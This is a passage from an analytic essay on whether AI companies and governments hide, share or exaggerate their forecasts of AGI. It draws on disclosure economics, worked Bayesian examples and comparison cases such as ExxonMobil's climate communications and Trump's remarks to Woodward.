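AI Now also exaggerates how soon AI companies say AGI will arrive, though Altman's and Amodei's actual forecasts were bold. It says the companies "constantly" assert that AGI is months or weeks away, and cites Altman's January post, which gives no date. It also cites a March 2025 CNBC interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AI that can match humans at any task was five to ten years away.

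### What researchers outside the companies thought

The exaggeration case relies heavily on a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to AI Now, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 84% considered the neural network designs behind large models insufficient for it. AI Now also cites *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, to support its claim that researchers had not accepted the industry's forecasts of AGI in as little as two years.

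These two questions were about methods, although many people read the survey as a vote against AGI arriving soon. A researcher could tell AAAI that scaling alone would fail and still expect someone to find the missing idea within five years, or could think that scaling would work but not until 2060. The companies weren't relying on scale alone. In late 2024 OpenAI began promoting reasoning models, which it trains to work through a problem in steps, and its researcher Noam Brown described the first of them, o1, as "a new scaling paradigm". A respondent's answer could depend on whether they counted reasoning models as a current approach.

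The survey shows that in early 2025 a large majority of responding researchers doubted that the most direct route to AGI would work. It is therefore reasonable to treat the companies' confidence as unusual, though the 80,000 Hours review of forecasts found that every expert group it covered had been shortening its estimates.

Some well-informed outsiders have since underestimated how much AI would speed up research. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it examined Anthropic. METR's central estimate was a speedup of about 2 times, though it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. A forecaster can be wrong about research speed and still be right about AGI, but the result weakens the assumption that the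 companies' predictions are always inflated.

### January 2025: a briefing and a denial

An episode in Washington is a good test of the rival views because Altman seemed to promise officials one thing and the public another.

On Sunday 19 January 2025 Axios reported that a top AI company, "possibly OpenAI", would announce a breakthrough within weeks, releasing "Ph.D.-level super-agents", AI tools that can do complex jobs by themselves. Altman had scheduled a closed-door briefing for US officials on 30 January. Unnamed sources in government and at the leading companies said progress had been exceeding projections, and several OpenAI staff had been telling friends they were "both jazzed and spooked". The columnists also cautioned that the AI world "is full of hype" and that investors have reason to exaggerate small advances. Two days later Fortune (2025) called the article "rather breathless".

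On the Monday, Altman denied that OpenAI had built AGI or was about to deploy it the following month. He posted that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and told fans to cut their expectations "100x".

Altman was answering a different rumour when he told the public to cut its expectations a hundredfold. That makes the contrast with the planned closed-door briefing of officials on super-agents less damning than it can be made to look. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) explains that some fans believed OpenAI had already built AGI in secret. They had seen hints in teasers posted by OpenAI employees, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had suggested that the company's reasoning models could produce the data to train stronger successors, until one of them could automate AI research. Brown had tried to calm people the Friday before, saying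 that many research problems remained unsolved.

The briefing was also less secret than it sounded. Six days before Axios reported it, OpenAI wrote in *AI in America* (2025), an economic policy paper dated 13 January, that Altman would hold a gathering in Washington on 30 January "to preview the state of AI advancement and how it can drive economic growth".

Members of Congress, their staff and representatives of the Trump administration attended the event. That day's edition of Axios' *AI+* (2025) said that OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, was due to give an off-the-record demonstration of features the company planned to introduce by the end of March. It was the first time OpenAI had shown US officials new technology before releasing it, though the products were due within about two months.

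A reporter was also in the room when OpenAI officials described what the company's products could do for the government and the economy, according to *Sam Altman's changing pitch to Washington* (2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had just shown that it could get similar results far more cheaply, but Altman insisted that staying ahead still required expensive computing infrastructure. Oren Cass, chief economist at the conservative think tank American Compass, sat through two hours of the presentation and called it a "wholly unimpressive preview" of technology that other companies seemed to have demonstrated already.

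Three days later, OpenAI launched an agent called deep research. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company promised the agent would do in tens of minutes what normally takes a person several hours. Deep research may or may not have been what Weil showed the officials. It was useful, but far from the "true replacement for human workers" that Axios had said a breakthrough might bring.

Altman published his bold forecast on 5 January, and on 20 January he corrected a false rumour about what had already been built. On the view that companies are open about their expectations, these statements are consistent, because a person can know, or think he knows, how to build something he has not yet built.

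Someone who thinks the expectation is exaggerated would point out that OpenAI's own employees had stirred up the excitement with teasers, and that the company then took a modest demonstration to Washington when it wanted political support for its data centres. Altman may have lowered expectations only because no product could have met them. This is possible, but it would be odd for a company that depends on inflated expectations to have its chief executive tell people to cut theirs a hundredfold. The "spooked" staff also seem to have believed in their own progress, although that detail comes from unnamed sources describing what employees had told their friends.

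In *A useful lesson in AI capabilities, and the misunderstandings thereof*, Cass wrote that people who predict a broad replacement of human judgment have a long record of misunderstanding what human judgment is. His criticism fits sincere error better than deliberate overselling, because he was accusing them of being wrong, and they could be wrong while believing what they say.

Supporters of the concealment view can still point to the off-the-record demonstration and to the projections that the companies were said to be exceeding. Axios gave no figures for those projections, so its readers could not tell how much progress the companies had expected or how far they had exceeded it. An internal forecast from late 2024 would be better evidence than anything that happened at the briefing.

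### What the concealment view can still claim

Someone who suspects concealment can accept the whole public record and reply that a forecast is the easiest thing to disclose. A company can say publicly that powerful AI may arrive by 2027 and still withhold the probability it gives that date, the test results that persuaded it, and its plans in case the date is right.

Anthropic's statement that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" gives no probability. An executive who privately put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 at 10% could have signed it, and so could one who put it at 70%. The two would run their companies quite differently, but a reader of the letter could not tell them apart. The vague wording could hide a gap in either direction. The company was understating its expectation if the private figure was 70%, and overselling if the figure was 10% and readers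 came away thinking powerful AI was likely.

The evidence behind a forecast matters because the forecasters have a commercial interest in being believed. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has strong private evidence of imminent AGI. She believes the company would announce "AGI soon" 90% of the time if it had such evidence and 80% of the time if it didn't, because the announcement attracts investors either way. By Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence), the announcement should raise her estimate to only about 22%. If she thought a company without the evidence would make the announcement just 10% of the time, her estimate should rise to about 69%. The figures are invented, but they show how a company can repeat its forecast and barely change a sensible listener's estimate unless it shows her the evidence.

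Outside specialists had likewise heard the companies' forecasts for years before METR's report, but many changed their minds only when METR, which had seen the data, published its conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks they should have believed the insiders earlier. Yet he evidently also thinks that insiders can publicize their forecasts and still have more to disclose. He backed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and said lawmakers should want to see the full report and everything else that the company and Amodei know.

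This reply defends a narrower claim than the original, that some insiders tell the public what they expect but withhold their reasons and exact numbers. A hidden probability could still count as strategic silence if it were much higher than the public statements suggest and the company gained from hiding it. But a company can withhold test results, which are evidence for an expectation, while stating the expectation itself frankly.

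The best-documented gap so far is of this smaller kind. It is between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report on whether AI had doubled the company's research speed. Anyone deciding how urgently to regulate Anthropic would want to know about it. But six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote about METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model, which limits the size of the gap.

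Intent also becomes harder to prove, because trade secrecy is a much more plausible excuse for withholding test results than for withholding a date alone. A company might redact its results to keep the public calm or to keep rivals from catching up, and readers couldn't tell which from the redacted page.

OpenAI has published proposals on taxes and working hours for the rest of society. A company's plans for its own models, such as when it would stop training one or keep it in-house, are more sensitive. Mills found people inside OpenAI and Anthropic still arguing about those questions in November 2026, so the companies may have had no settled plans to hide.

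The public forecasts also do little to answer the accusation against governments. An official at the White House science office could have read Anthropic's public letter in March 2025, believed it and still kept quiet.

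## Who gains from silence and who gains from speaking

An official who believed Anthropic's forecast might or might not want to keep quiet about it, depending on how listeners would interpret the silence. Economists have studied this problem mostly for sellers who know more than their customers. Their early results suggest that silence should rarely work, and later ones explain why it often does.

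### When silence gives the answer away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. He may leave a box unlabelled, but he may not lie on the label, and buyers know that he has counted the apples. They conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. For the same reason, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six, so he gains nothing by being vague and prints the true number.

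The same reasoning works with many sellers. Suppose each company in a group has a new AI model worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and can prove that value for free. If they all stay silent, investors price each model at the average, 50. Companies with models worth more than 50 therefore do better by publishing. The remaining models average 25, so companies with models worth more than 25 publish too, and the average falls to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a company whose model is worth nothing has no reason to publish.

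Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data, each of which he can report or conceal but not falsify. He can always report everything, so he never earns less than the full truth would bring. Buyers who understand his motives value the product correctly on average, so salesmen as a group can't earn more than the truth would bring. Each salesman therefore earns exactly what the truth would bring and gains nothing by concealing data.

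If this held for AI, laws that compel companies to disclose, like those Helen Toner proposed to the Senate, would add little to a law against lying. Listeners would assume the worst about any company that stayed silent, but investors would assume its model was disappointing, while regulators would assume it was dangerous.

The result depends on claims that are truthful and easy to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A forecast of AGI is more like the doctor's claim, because nobody can check it before the date arrives, and perhaps not even then if the forecaster never defined AGI. Test scores are more like the diamond's weight when outsiders can repeat the test.

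Grossman's remedy for claims that are hard to check is a warranty. Buyers can't easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see when it breaks down, so the seller of a good car can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Buyers then grow suspicious of anyone who offers less than full cover. An AI company could warrant a forecast by promising to pay a penalty if a precisely defined milestone wasn't reached by a given date. Neither Altman's post of January 2025 nor Anthropic's letter to the White House offered such a warranty.

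Listeners also have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's many pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Similarly, an AI company with fifty test scores and room for ten in its announcement would publish its ten best. Sensible readers would infer that the other forty were no better than the worst of those ten, but would not know the actual scores.

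### How silence comes back

Disclosure often costs a company money, because it may have to pay somebody to verify its figures or the figures may help a rival. The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added such a cost to the theory in 1983. Zhu gives Verrecchia's main result in the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*: the manager withholds any news at or below a certain threshold and discloses anything better. Smith makes the threshold easy to calculate in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* by leaving out investors' dislike of risk.

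Keep the values from 0 to 100 and let disclosure cost 10. Call the threshold *v*. A company exactly at the threshold gains equally from speaking and from silence. If it speaks, it ends up with *v* − 10. If it stays silent, investors give it the average value of the silent companies, which are spread evenly between 0 and *v*, so it gets *v*/2. Therefore:

*v* − 10 = *v*/2, which gives *v* = 20.

A company worth 30 speaks because it keeps 20 after costs, more than the 10 it would get by staying silent. A company worth 15 would keep only 5, so it stays silent. In this example, companies speak only if they are worth more than twice the cost, so a cost of 40 would silence every company worth less than 80. Once the cost reaches 50, even the best company gains nothing by speaking, so they all stay silent.

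Smith adds that companies would be better off if they could commit in advance never to disclose. Investors are right on average, so disclosure can't raise the average price and only adds costs. With a cost of 10, the average company ends up with 42, compared with 50 if none disclosed. A company can therefore have a good reason to refuse all comment on unreleased models before it knows how they will turn out. If it refuses whether the results are good or bad, outsiders learn nothing from the refusal.

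Smith says a common criticism of Verrecchia's model is that the cost of disclosure stays the same whatever the news. In AI it probably rises with the importance of the result. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which another party can harm the company and is more likely to do so after good news. In some outcomes of that model, the company discloses only moderate values. An AI company that feared this kind of harm from a regulator would publish results good enough to reassure investors and keep quiet about disappointing or spectacular ones. The public would see steady progress. This is close to the concealment view's claim about capabilities, and it could happen without any agreement between companies.

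Smith suggests that a firm's decision to share good news may depend most on whether the news is also good for its competitors. A company that has cut its own costs may want competitors to know, because they may retreat. A company that has found a method that would work for any firm has more reason to hide it, which is close to Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions.

Such costs hardly explain silence about an expected AGI date on its own. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose disclosure would not change their firm's future earnings, such as a forecast of annual profits. One answer, given in Smith's lecture, is that outsiders can't tell whether a manager has any such information.

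Suppose there are 200 companies and disclosure is free. Half of them have no results and can't prove that they have none. Those companies are worth 50 on average. The other 100 know their values, which are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the informed companies below *v* keep quiet, there are 100 + *v* silent companies, and the threshold company gains equally from speaking and from silence when its value equals their average:

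*v* = (100 × 50 + *v* × *v*/2) / (100 + *v*), which gives *v* ≈ 41.

So about 41 companies with poor results hide among 100 that know nothing. If a company is silent, an outsider should lower the estimated chance that it is informed from 50% to about 29% (41 out of 141). If nine companies in ten were informed, the threshold for staying silent would fall to about 24. Proof that a company has measured something therefore makes the result harder to hide, even if the measurement itself stays private. When METR reported that Anthropic had redacted much of its most informative evidence, readers could no longer assume that Anthropic had none.

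Smith doubts that this account fits profit forecasts, since a firm must have some worthwhile information about its own earnings. It would be just as odd for a company trying to build AGI to have no opinion on when it might succeed. Dye (1986) mentions in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* that managers acquire private information by reading and drafting budgets. To draft its budget, an AI company has to assume something about what its models will be able to do.

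The account fits governments better, because a ministry might really have no forecast. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* applies the same idea to witnesses such as former US attorney general Alberto Gonzales. Listeners have to judge both the facts and how much the witness knows about them. They face the same problem with a minister who says little about AI, and she can't easily prove that her department has no secret estimate.

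### One forecast, several audiences

In these models the seller wants every listener to believe the same thing, but a forecast that AI will soon do most office work may please investors and ambitious recruits while alarming regulators, voters and office workers. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses when a speaker facing such different audiences can be believed. In its model, the speaker can freely make any claim and nobody can verify it, which describes most AGI forecasts well.

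One of their examples is a firm that wants the agencies that rate its bonds to think it is rich and its workers' union to think it is poor. Neither should believe what the firm tells it in private. If the firm has to make one statement to both, the temptations to overstate and to understate its wealth may cancel out.

An AI company is in a similar position with investors and regulators. Suppose it privately knows whether progress will be fast or slow. Convincing investors that progress will be fast rather than slow is worth 10 to the company if it is true, but 5 if it is false, because the company will later have to explain the missing results. Convincing regulators of the same thing leads to rules that cost the company 7 either way. In private, the company would always say "fast" to investors and "slow" to regulators, so neither would learn anything. A public statement reaches both audiences,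 so a true "fast" is worth 10 − 7 = 3 and a false one is worth 5 − 7 = −2. The company therefore says "fast" in public only when it is true, and both audiences can believe it.

The result changes with the cost of regulation:

| Cost if regulators believe "fast" | Value of a true "fast" | Value of a false "fast" | What the company says |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 8 | 3 | "Fast", whatever it knows |
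| 7 | 3 | −2 | The truth |
| 12 | −2 | −7 | "Slow", whatever it knows |

The figures are invented, but they show how the same company could exaggerate its progress under weak regulation and play it down under severe regulation. Fully rational listeners would ignore its claims in both cases. Exaggeration benefits the company only if some listeners believe the claim, as they may if they don't know what the company stands to gain.

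Public statements restrain a company only if investors and officials both hear them. Anthropic's published letter of March 2025 let both groups read the same forecast. A company can escape this restraint by telling investors that breakthroughs are imminent and separately telling regulators that it makes ordinary software, at least until someone compares the two accounts.

*Lobbying with two audiences* compares public and private certification, in which the sender has evidence that listeners can verify. It finds that the sender may reveal everything to each audience separately but not to both together, and that in that case public communication is always better for the sender. An AI company might therefore show complete test results to a regulator and to a large investor in separate meetings, but publish only part of them. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022), in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise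 Acquisition and Price Informativeness*, say that research on disclosure has neglected this choice of audience, although securities law limits how freely a listed company can make it.

A speaker can also gain by withholding what it knows. Farrell and Gibbons describe a government that plans to build a highway through one of two neighbourhoods. If it doesn't say which, residents of both may keep investing in their homes. A labour ministry that expected AI to replace accountants before lawyers, or lawyers before accountants, might stay vague for the same reason, so that students would keep enrolling in both subjects. Students who trained for the profession replaced first would be worse off for not having been told.

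### What each group stands to gain and lose

The table applies this reasoning to four groups of insiders. It lists plausible incentives, and individuals will weigh them differently.

| Who | What they gain by speaking | What they lose by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Investment, recruits, influence over new laws, credit for an early warning | Freedom from stricter rules, public goodwill if the news is about jobs, any lead over rivals that the details reveal |
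| Employees | A clear conscience, public standing, a chance to change policy | Access to decisions, colleagues' trust, possibly their job, with legal penalties in some cases |
| Elected officials | Credit for foresight, support for new spending or laws | Credibility if nothing happens, calm markets, the excuse that nobody warned them |
| Security agencies | Larger budgets, better-defended companies | Secrecy about their sources, any advantage over foreign rivals, companies' willingness to confide in them |

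Company leaders and employees differ most in who benefits when they speak. A chief executive who forecasts superintelligence may attract billions for his company. An employee who does the same suffers most of the harm herself, while any benefit goes mainly to the public. She therefore has reason to speak anonymously, like the staff who confided in Gladstone AI, or after leaving, like the former insiders who testified to the Senate.

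An elected official has to think about blame. Suppose she privately puts the chance of drastic change during her term at 30%. If she cared only about blame, she would warn the public only if being caught silent would bring her more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as much blame as a false alarm. But she can share the blame for silence with every other government that said nothing, while she would take the blame for a false alarm alone. If she gives a warning, people will also ask what she plans to do, which is awkward if she has no plan.

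Fear of blame can also stop her from finding out. If she commissions a forecast, it may later prove that she knew, so she is safer if nobody in her department writes one. The government may then have no forecast to hide, as the fourth of the rival views maintains.

Rivalry between states can give governments reason to stay quiet or to raise the alarm. A government that believes it is ahead may not want its rival to know how much the lead is worth. One that believes it is behind may want to frighten its legislature into funding a race, with some of the money going to its security agencies. Public diplomacy doesn't remove these incentives. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that if heads of state had to negotiate entirely in public, their talks might contain nothing but posturing. Two governments that both feared superintelligence might admit it to each other more readily in private, but their citizens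 would learn nothing from the conversation.

### Would the public panic?

The 2025 Axios column gave fear of spooking workers as one reason the US government said little about AI and jobs. Officials have long had similar fears about floods, fires and accidents, but disaster sociologists have mostly found those fears exaggerated. Enrico Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in the United States in 1963, concluded that panic was rare. People in danger usually look for their families, help strangers and leave in a fairly orderly way. They are more likely to flee in panic when they believe they may be trapped and see the way out closing.

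Lee Clarke and Caron Chess, two researchers at Rutgers University, used the term "elite panic" in 2008 to describe how people in charge may fear a public panic, cause one by what they do, or panic themselves. An official who fears a public panic may hold back a warning, which leaves people less time to prepare.

Warnings sometimes provoke a larger response than officials intend. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children near the plant to leave, and many other people left too. They were being cautious about a danger that officials had explained badly, rather than panicking. In other emergencies, officials struggle to get people to move at all. People may be similarly reluctant to act on warnings about AI, judging by the disbelief Amodei complained of.

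Nothing in the research on fires and floods suggests that voters would riot if a minister published an estimate of job losses from AI. Some might change careers or save more, which would be sensible if the estimate was sound. The research is only a rough guide here, because AI might threaten people's livelihoods over several years.

Officials have better grounds for worrying about markets. In a bank run, even a depositor who thinks the bank is healthy has a reason to withdraw her money if she expects others to do so, because those who come late may get nothing. An official forecast that AI would soon wipe out an industry could set off a similar rush among the industry's lenders and ruin firms that might have adapted. A finance ministry might therefore delay or soften such a forecast without holding a low opinion of the public. The risk of a rush would justify care over timing and wording,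 but hardly years of silence, since lenders will eventually notice the change anyway and will then have less time to adjust.

Officials' motives, however, depend on what they believe. A minister who wrongly expects a panic has as much reason to stay quiet as one who is right. Disaster research undermines fear of panic as a justification for silence, but a minister may still have kept quiet because of it.

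### Which behaviour the incentives predict

Total silence is likely when every disclosure hurts the speaker, no audience rewards it, and outsiders can't tell whether the speaker knows anything. Security agencies come closest to meeting these conditions, followed by ministries that fear blame. Leaders of AI companies are unlikely to stay completely silent, because investors and recruits reward them for talking and everyone assumes they have an opinion.

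People who have checkable information and several audiences can benefit from telling some audiences more than others. Company leaders with test results are the clearest case, and they have reason to withhold very good results as well as poor ones. Security agencies may brief ministers and threatened companies while telling the public nothing. Employees may tell a reporter things they would not put their names to.

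Exaggeration is most likely when nobody can check the claim, one audience rewards it and no other audience punishes it. A company that gives a date for AGI while raising money under light regulation meets all three conditions. An agency that wants a larger budget to keep up with a foreign rival may meet them too.

The same company could therefore exaggerate how soon rapid change will come and also conceal its results, although people usually treat exaggeration and concealment as competing explanations. Governments have stronger incentives than companies to say nothing at all, but they are also more likely than companies to be silent because they have no forecast.

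Having an incentive to speak or stay silent doesn't prove that someone acted on it. Smith reports that managers often disclose bad news, and cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that they do so more often than these models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out later. The leaders and staff of AI companies may have similar reasons to say more than their immediate interests would suggest.

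## What evidence could tell the views apart

A company might benefit from hiding a forecast without having one, so incentives can't show which of the four views is right. Evidence can help only if it would be more likely if one view were true than if another were.

### The disputed points

The views disagree on four points.

| Disputed point | Concealment | Openness | Exaggeration | No settled government view |
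|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are private forecasts faster than public ones? | Yes | No, they are about the same | No, they are slower | Officials' private guesses vary widely |
| Is the difference deliberate? | Yes, someone softened the public version | No, secrecy about methods or loose wording explains it | Yes, someone inflated the public version | No, officials had no agreed forecast to alter |
| Do governments hold a forecast? | Yes, and it is faster than they admit | If so, it resembles what is already public | If so, officials took it from the companies | No, or departments contradict each other |
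| Would the withheld material change a reasonable person's mind? | Yes, towards faster change | Not much | Yes, towards slower change | Only about how prepared governments are |

One private forecast and one public forecast could settle the first point for a company if the same people made both at about the same time, using the same definition of AGI and a similar probability.

Evidence of intent is most likely to come from instructions about wording. Suppose someone leaks a corrected draft of a company speech that originally predicted rapid AI change "probably by 2028". If a lawyer deleted the name of an unreleased model but kept the date, the company was probably protecting a trade secret. If a press officer changed the date to "in the coming decades", the company was hiding what it expected.

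To show that a government holds a forecast, a document would need to include a date or range, a probability, and some sign that more than one official had agreed to the forecast. One adviser's memo or a contingency plan wouldn't be enough. Budget assumptions would be better evidence, because a finance ministry that expected AI to replace many office workers by 2030 would have to change its income tax forecast.

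Outsiders can't judge the importance of material they haven't seen, but a reviewer who has seen it can tell them whether it matters. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) included a statement that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR also read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and described the redactions in its review. A similar statement about AGI forecasts would be valuable, but these two reviews were about rogue agents and sabotage.

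Private material can also be poor evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and questions, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A leaked survey could therefore show that staff expected faster change than their company admitted, without giving others much reason to expect it.

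### How far evidence should move an estimate

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a view. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the view is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the view is false. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule becomes a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is concealing an expectation of rapid change (all percentages here are illustrative). Her odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. She then learns that the company's chief executive has briefed officials behind closed doors. She thinks such a briefing is 90% likely if the company is concealing that expectation and 60% likely otherwise, because companies also brief officials to show off products. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so her new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which is a probability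 of 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27%.

Suppose that instead of the briefing she learns of a private document in which the company's leaders give a faster estimate than their public one. She thinks one is 50% likely to turn up if the company is concealing something and 10% likely otherwise. The ratio is 5, so her odds rise to 1.25 and her probability of concealment rises from 20% to about 56%. Even if the company is concealing something, she is less likely to see the document than the briefing, but the document is much stronger evidence because she would rarely see one if the company were not concealing anything.

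| What the reader learns | Probability if concealing | Probability otherwise | Likelihood ratio | New estimate, starting from 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The company gave a closed-door briefing | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Its leaders' private estimate is faster than their public one | 50% | 10% | 5 | 56% |
| One enthusiastic researcher wrote a memo with a faster estimate | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 24% |
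| A thorough search found no faster estimate by its leaders | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 12% |

The researcher's memo is weak evidence because a large company employs people with all sorts of forecasts. Readers may reasonably dispute any of these percentages, but the dispute would then be about a specific question, such as how often a company with nothing to hide would produce such a document.

### Anonymous reports and missing leaks

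Suppose five anonymous insiders each tell a reporter that their bosses privately expect AGI sooner than they admit. A reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that this claim is true. She thinks each report is 60% likely if the claim is true and 30% likely if it is false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the reports are independent, their combined ratio is 32, and her estimate should rise to 89%. If all five insiders are repeating what one colleague told them, the reports count as only one, and her estimate should rise to 33%.

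Most real cases fall between these extremes. People in AI companies and AI policy often know one another, read the same posts and hear the same rumours, and the anonymous executives in Axios's reports may have influenced one another too. Readers usually can't tell whether this happened. A reporter can help by asking each source how they know, and by looking for details the sources could not have got from one another. Reports from rival companies are stronger evidence than reports from one team, though they can still share an origin.

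The absence of leaks is just as easy to misuse. Someone who suspects concealment can say the companies keep secrets well, while someone who thinks the companies are open can say there was nothing to leak. If a document does leak, someone who suspects exaggeration can say the company planted it to excite investors. Neither a leak nor the absence of one supports a view that fits both equally well.

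The remedy is to decide beforehand how likely a leak would be under each view. If finding a private document would raise the reader's estimate, finding none after a real search has to lower it. In the table, a thorough search that finds nothing lowers the estimate from 20% to 12%. But outsiders have hardly searched AI companies' files. If a limited search were only a tenth as likely to find the document (5% if the company is concealing and 1% otherwise), finding nothing would lower the estimate only to about 19%.

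Voluntary disclosure has a similar limit as evidence. Disclosing bad news is a sign of candour, but a company might disclose moderately bad news to distract from something worse. Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by how much alarming information Anthropic chose to disclose in August 2026, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he approved only on the condition that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

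### ExxonMobil's papers and advertisements

Researchers have documented a gap between private and public statements in the oil industry. In 2015 journalists uncovered internal memos showing that Exxon's scientists had been warning executives about global warming since at least 1977. ExxonMobil denied suppressing research, published some of the documents and invited critics to read them all. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared those documents with the company's public statements.

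Their 187 documents included 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications and 36 New York Times advertorials, which are paid advertisements in the style of editorials. They classified each document by whether its writers accepted that climate change was real and human-caused, doubted it, did both or took no position. To test the method, both researchers separately classified the same random sample of 36 documents and agreed on the overall position in 89% of cases.

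Some doubt was reasonable in the early years, so they excused doubts about warming in documents up to 1990 and doubts about human responsibility in documents up to 1995. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, first concluded in 1990 that the planet was warming and in 1995 that humans were responsible.

Among documents that took a position, the writers accepted human-caused climate change in 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents, but in only 12% of the advertorials. They expressed doubt in 81% of the advertorials.

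The figure for internal papers depends heavily on the allowance for early doubt. Without that allowance, 61% of the papers mixed acceptance with doubt, and only 17% contained acceptance alone. In 1982, for example, an internal briefing gave a best estimate of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, but noted that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet. Exxon's staff were therefore uncertain in private, but the advertisements told the public mainly about their doubts and much less about what they accepted.

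The dates also complicate the comparison, because all but two of the internal papers were older than the 1990 IPCC report, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. But Supran and Oreskes found the same pattern when they used only documents from overlapping years. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the company's scientists also published papers that contradicted the advertisements it was running at the time.

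Because ExxonMobil had published those papers, the two researchers concluded that it had misled the public but had not suppressed the science. Half of its peer-reviewed papers had 21 citations or fewer, whereas the advertorials reached millions of readers. An AI company could similarly put its frankest forecasts in technical reports while giving reassuring television interviews.

The evidence of intent is Exxon's communications plan, which by 1988–89 included the aim to "emphasize the uncertainty" in scientific conclusions about the greenhouse effect. The first advertorial on the subject appeared in 1989.

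Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, objected that the study covered less than 3% of the advertorials and blurred the distinction between Exxon and Mobil, which merged only in 1999. If the companies are separate, one company's private paper can't show that the other's advertisement was insincere. Supran and Oreskes answered in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on global warming, and that their later analysis of 1,448 advertisements strengthened the result. They also presented a 1983 Mobil report warning that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could raise the earth's temperature. Swarup had cited a review critical of the study without disclosing that ExxonMobil paid for it. Supran and Oreskes aren't entirely neutral either, since both have given expert input to some lawsuits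 against oil companies.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) then tested how accurate the company's forecasts had been. It compared 16 temperature projections, from seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers written between 1977 and 2003, with temperatures observed up to 2019. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with the observed temperatures, depending on the method. On average, ExxonMobil's scientists had projected 0.20 °C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04 °C, almost the same as the 0.19 °C in 18 academic and government projections.

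The three researchers also calculated a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than predicting no change in temperature. The 16 projections averaged 67%, and those from models that company scientists had built or run averaged 72% to 75%. Yet in 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that projections of future climate rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation".

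ExxonMobil's scientists knew about as much about global warming as outside scientists, whose forecasts were already public. Learning that the company privately agreed with those forecasts would still have mattered to a reasonable person, because an oil company had strong reason to hope they were wrong. The early warnings inside the company dated from 1977 and took 38 years to become public, in 2015.

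### Trump's conversations with Woodward

The journalist Bob Woodward exposed a gap between private and public statements much faster. He interviewed President Donald Trump 18 times between December 2019 and July 2020 for his book *Rage*, according to *New book reveals Trump played down the virus despite understanding its severity* (Freking and Miller, 2020). *What President Trump said about the coronavirus versus what Bob Woodward recorded* (Kingston, 2020) compares Trump's remarks to Woodward with his public statements.

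On 7 February 2020 Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the coronavirus was "more deadly than even your strenuous flu". Three days later he told a rally that it might miraculously go away by April. These remarks are weaker evidence of a gap between his private and public views than they seem, because a deadly virus can still fade away, and Trump also told Woodward that he thought China's president would have it "in good shape".

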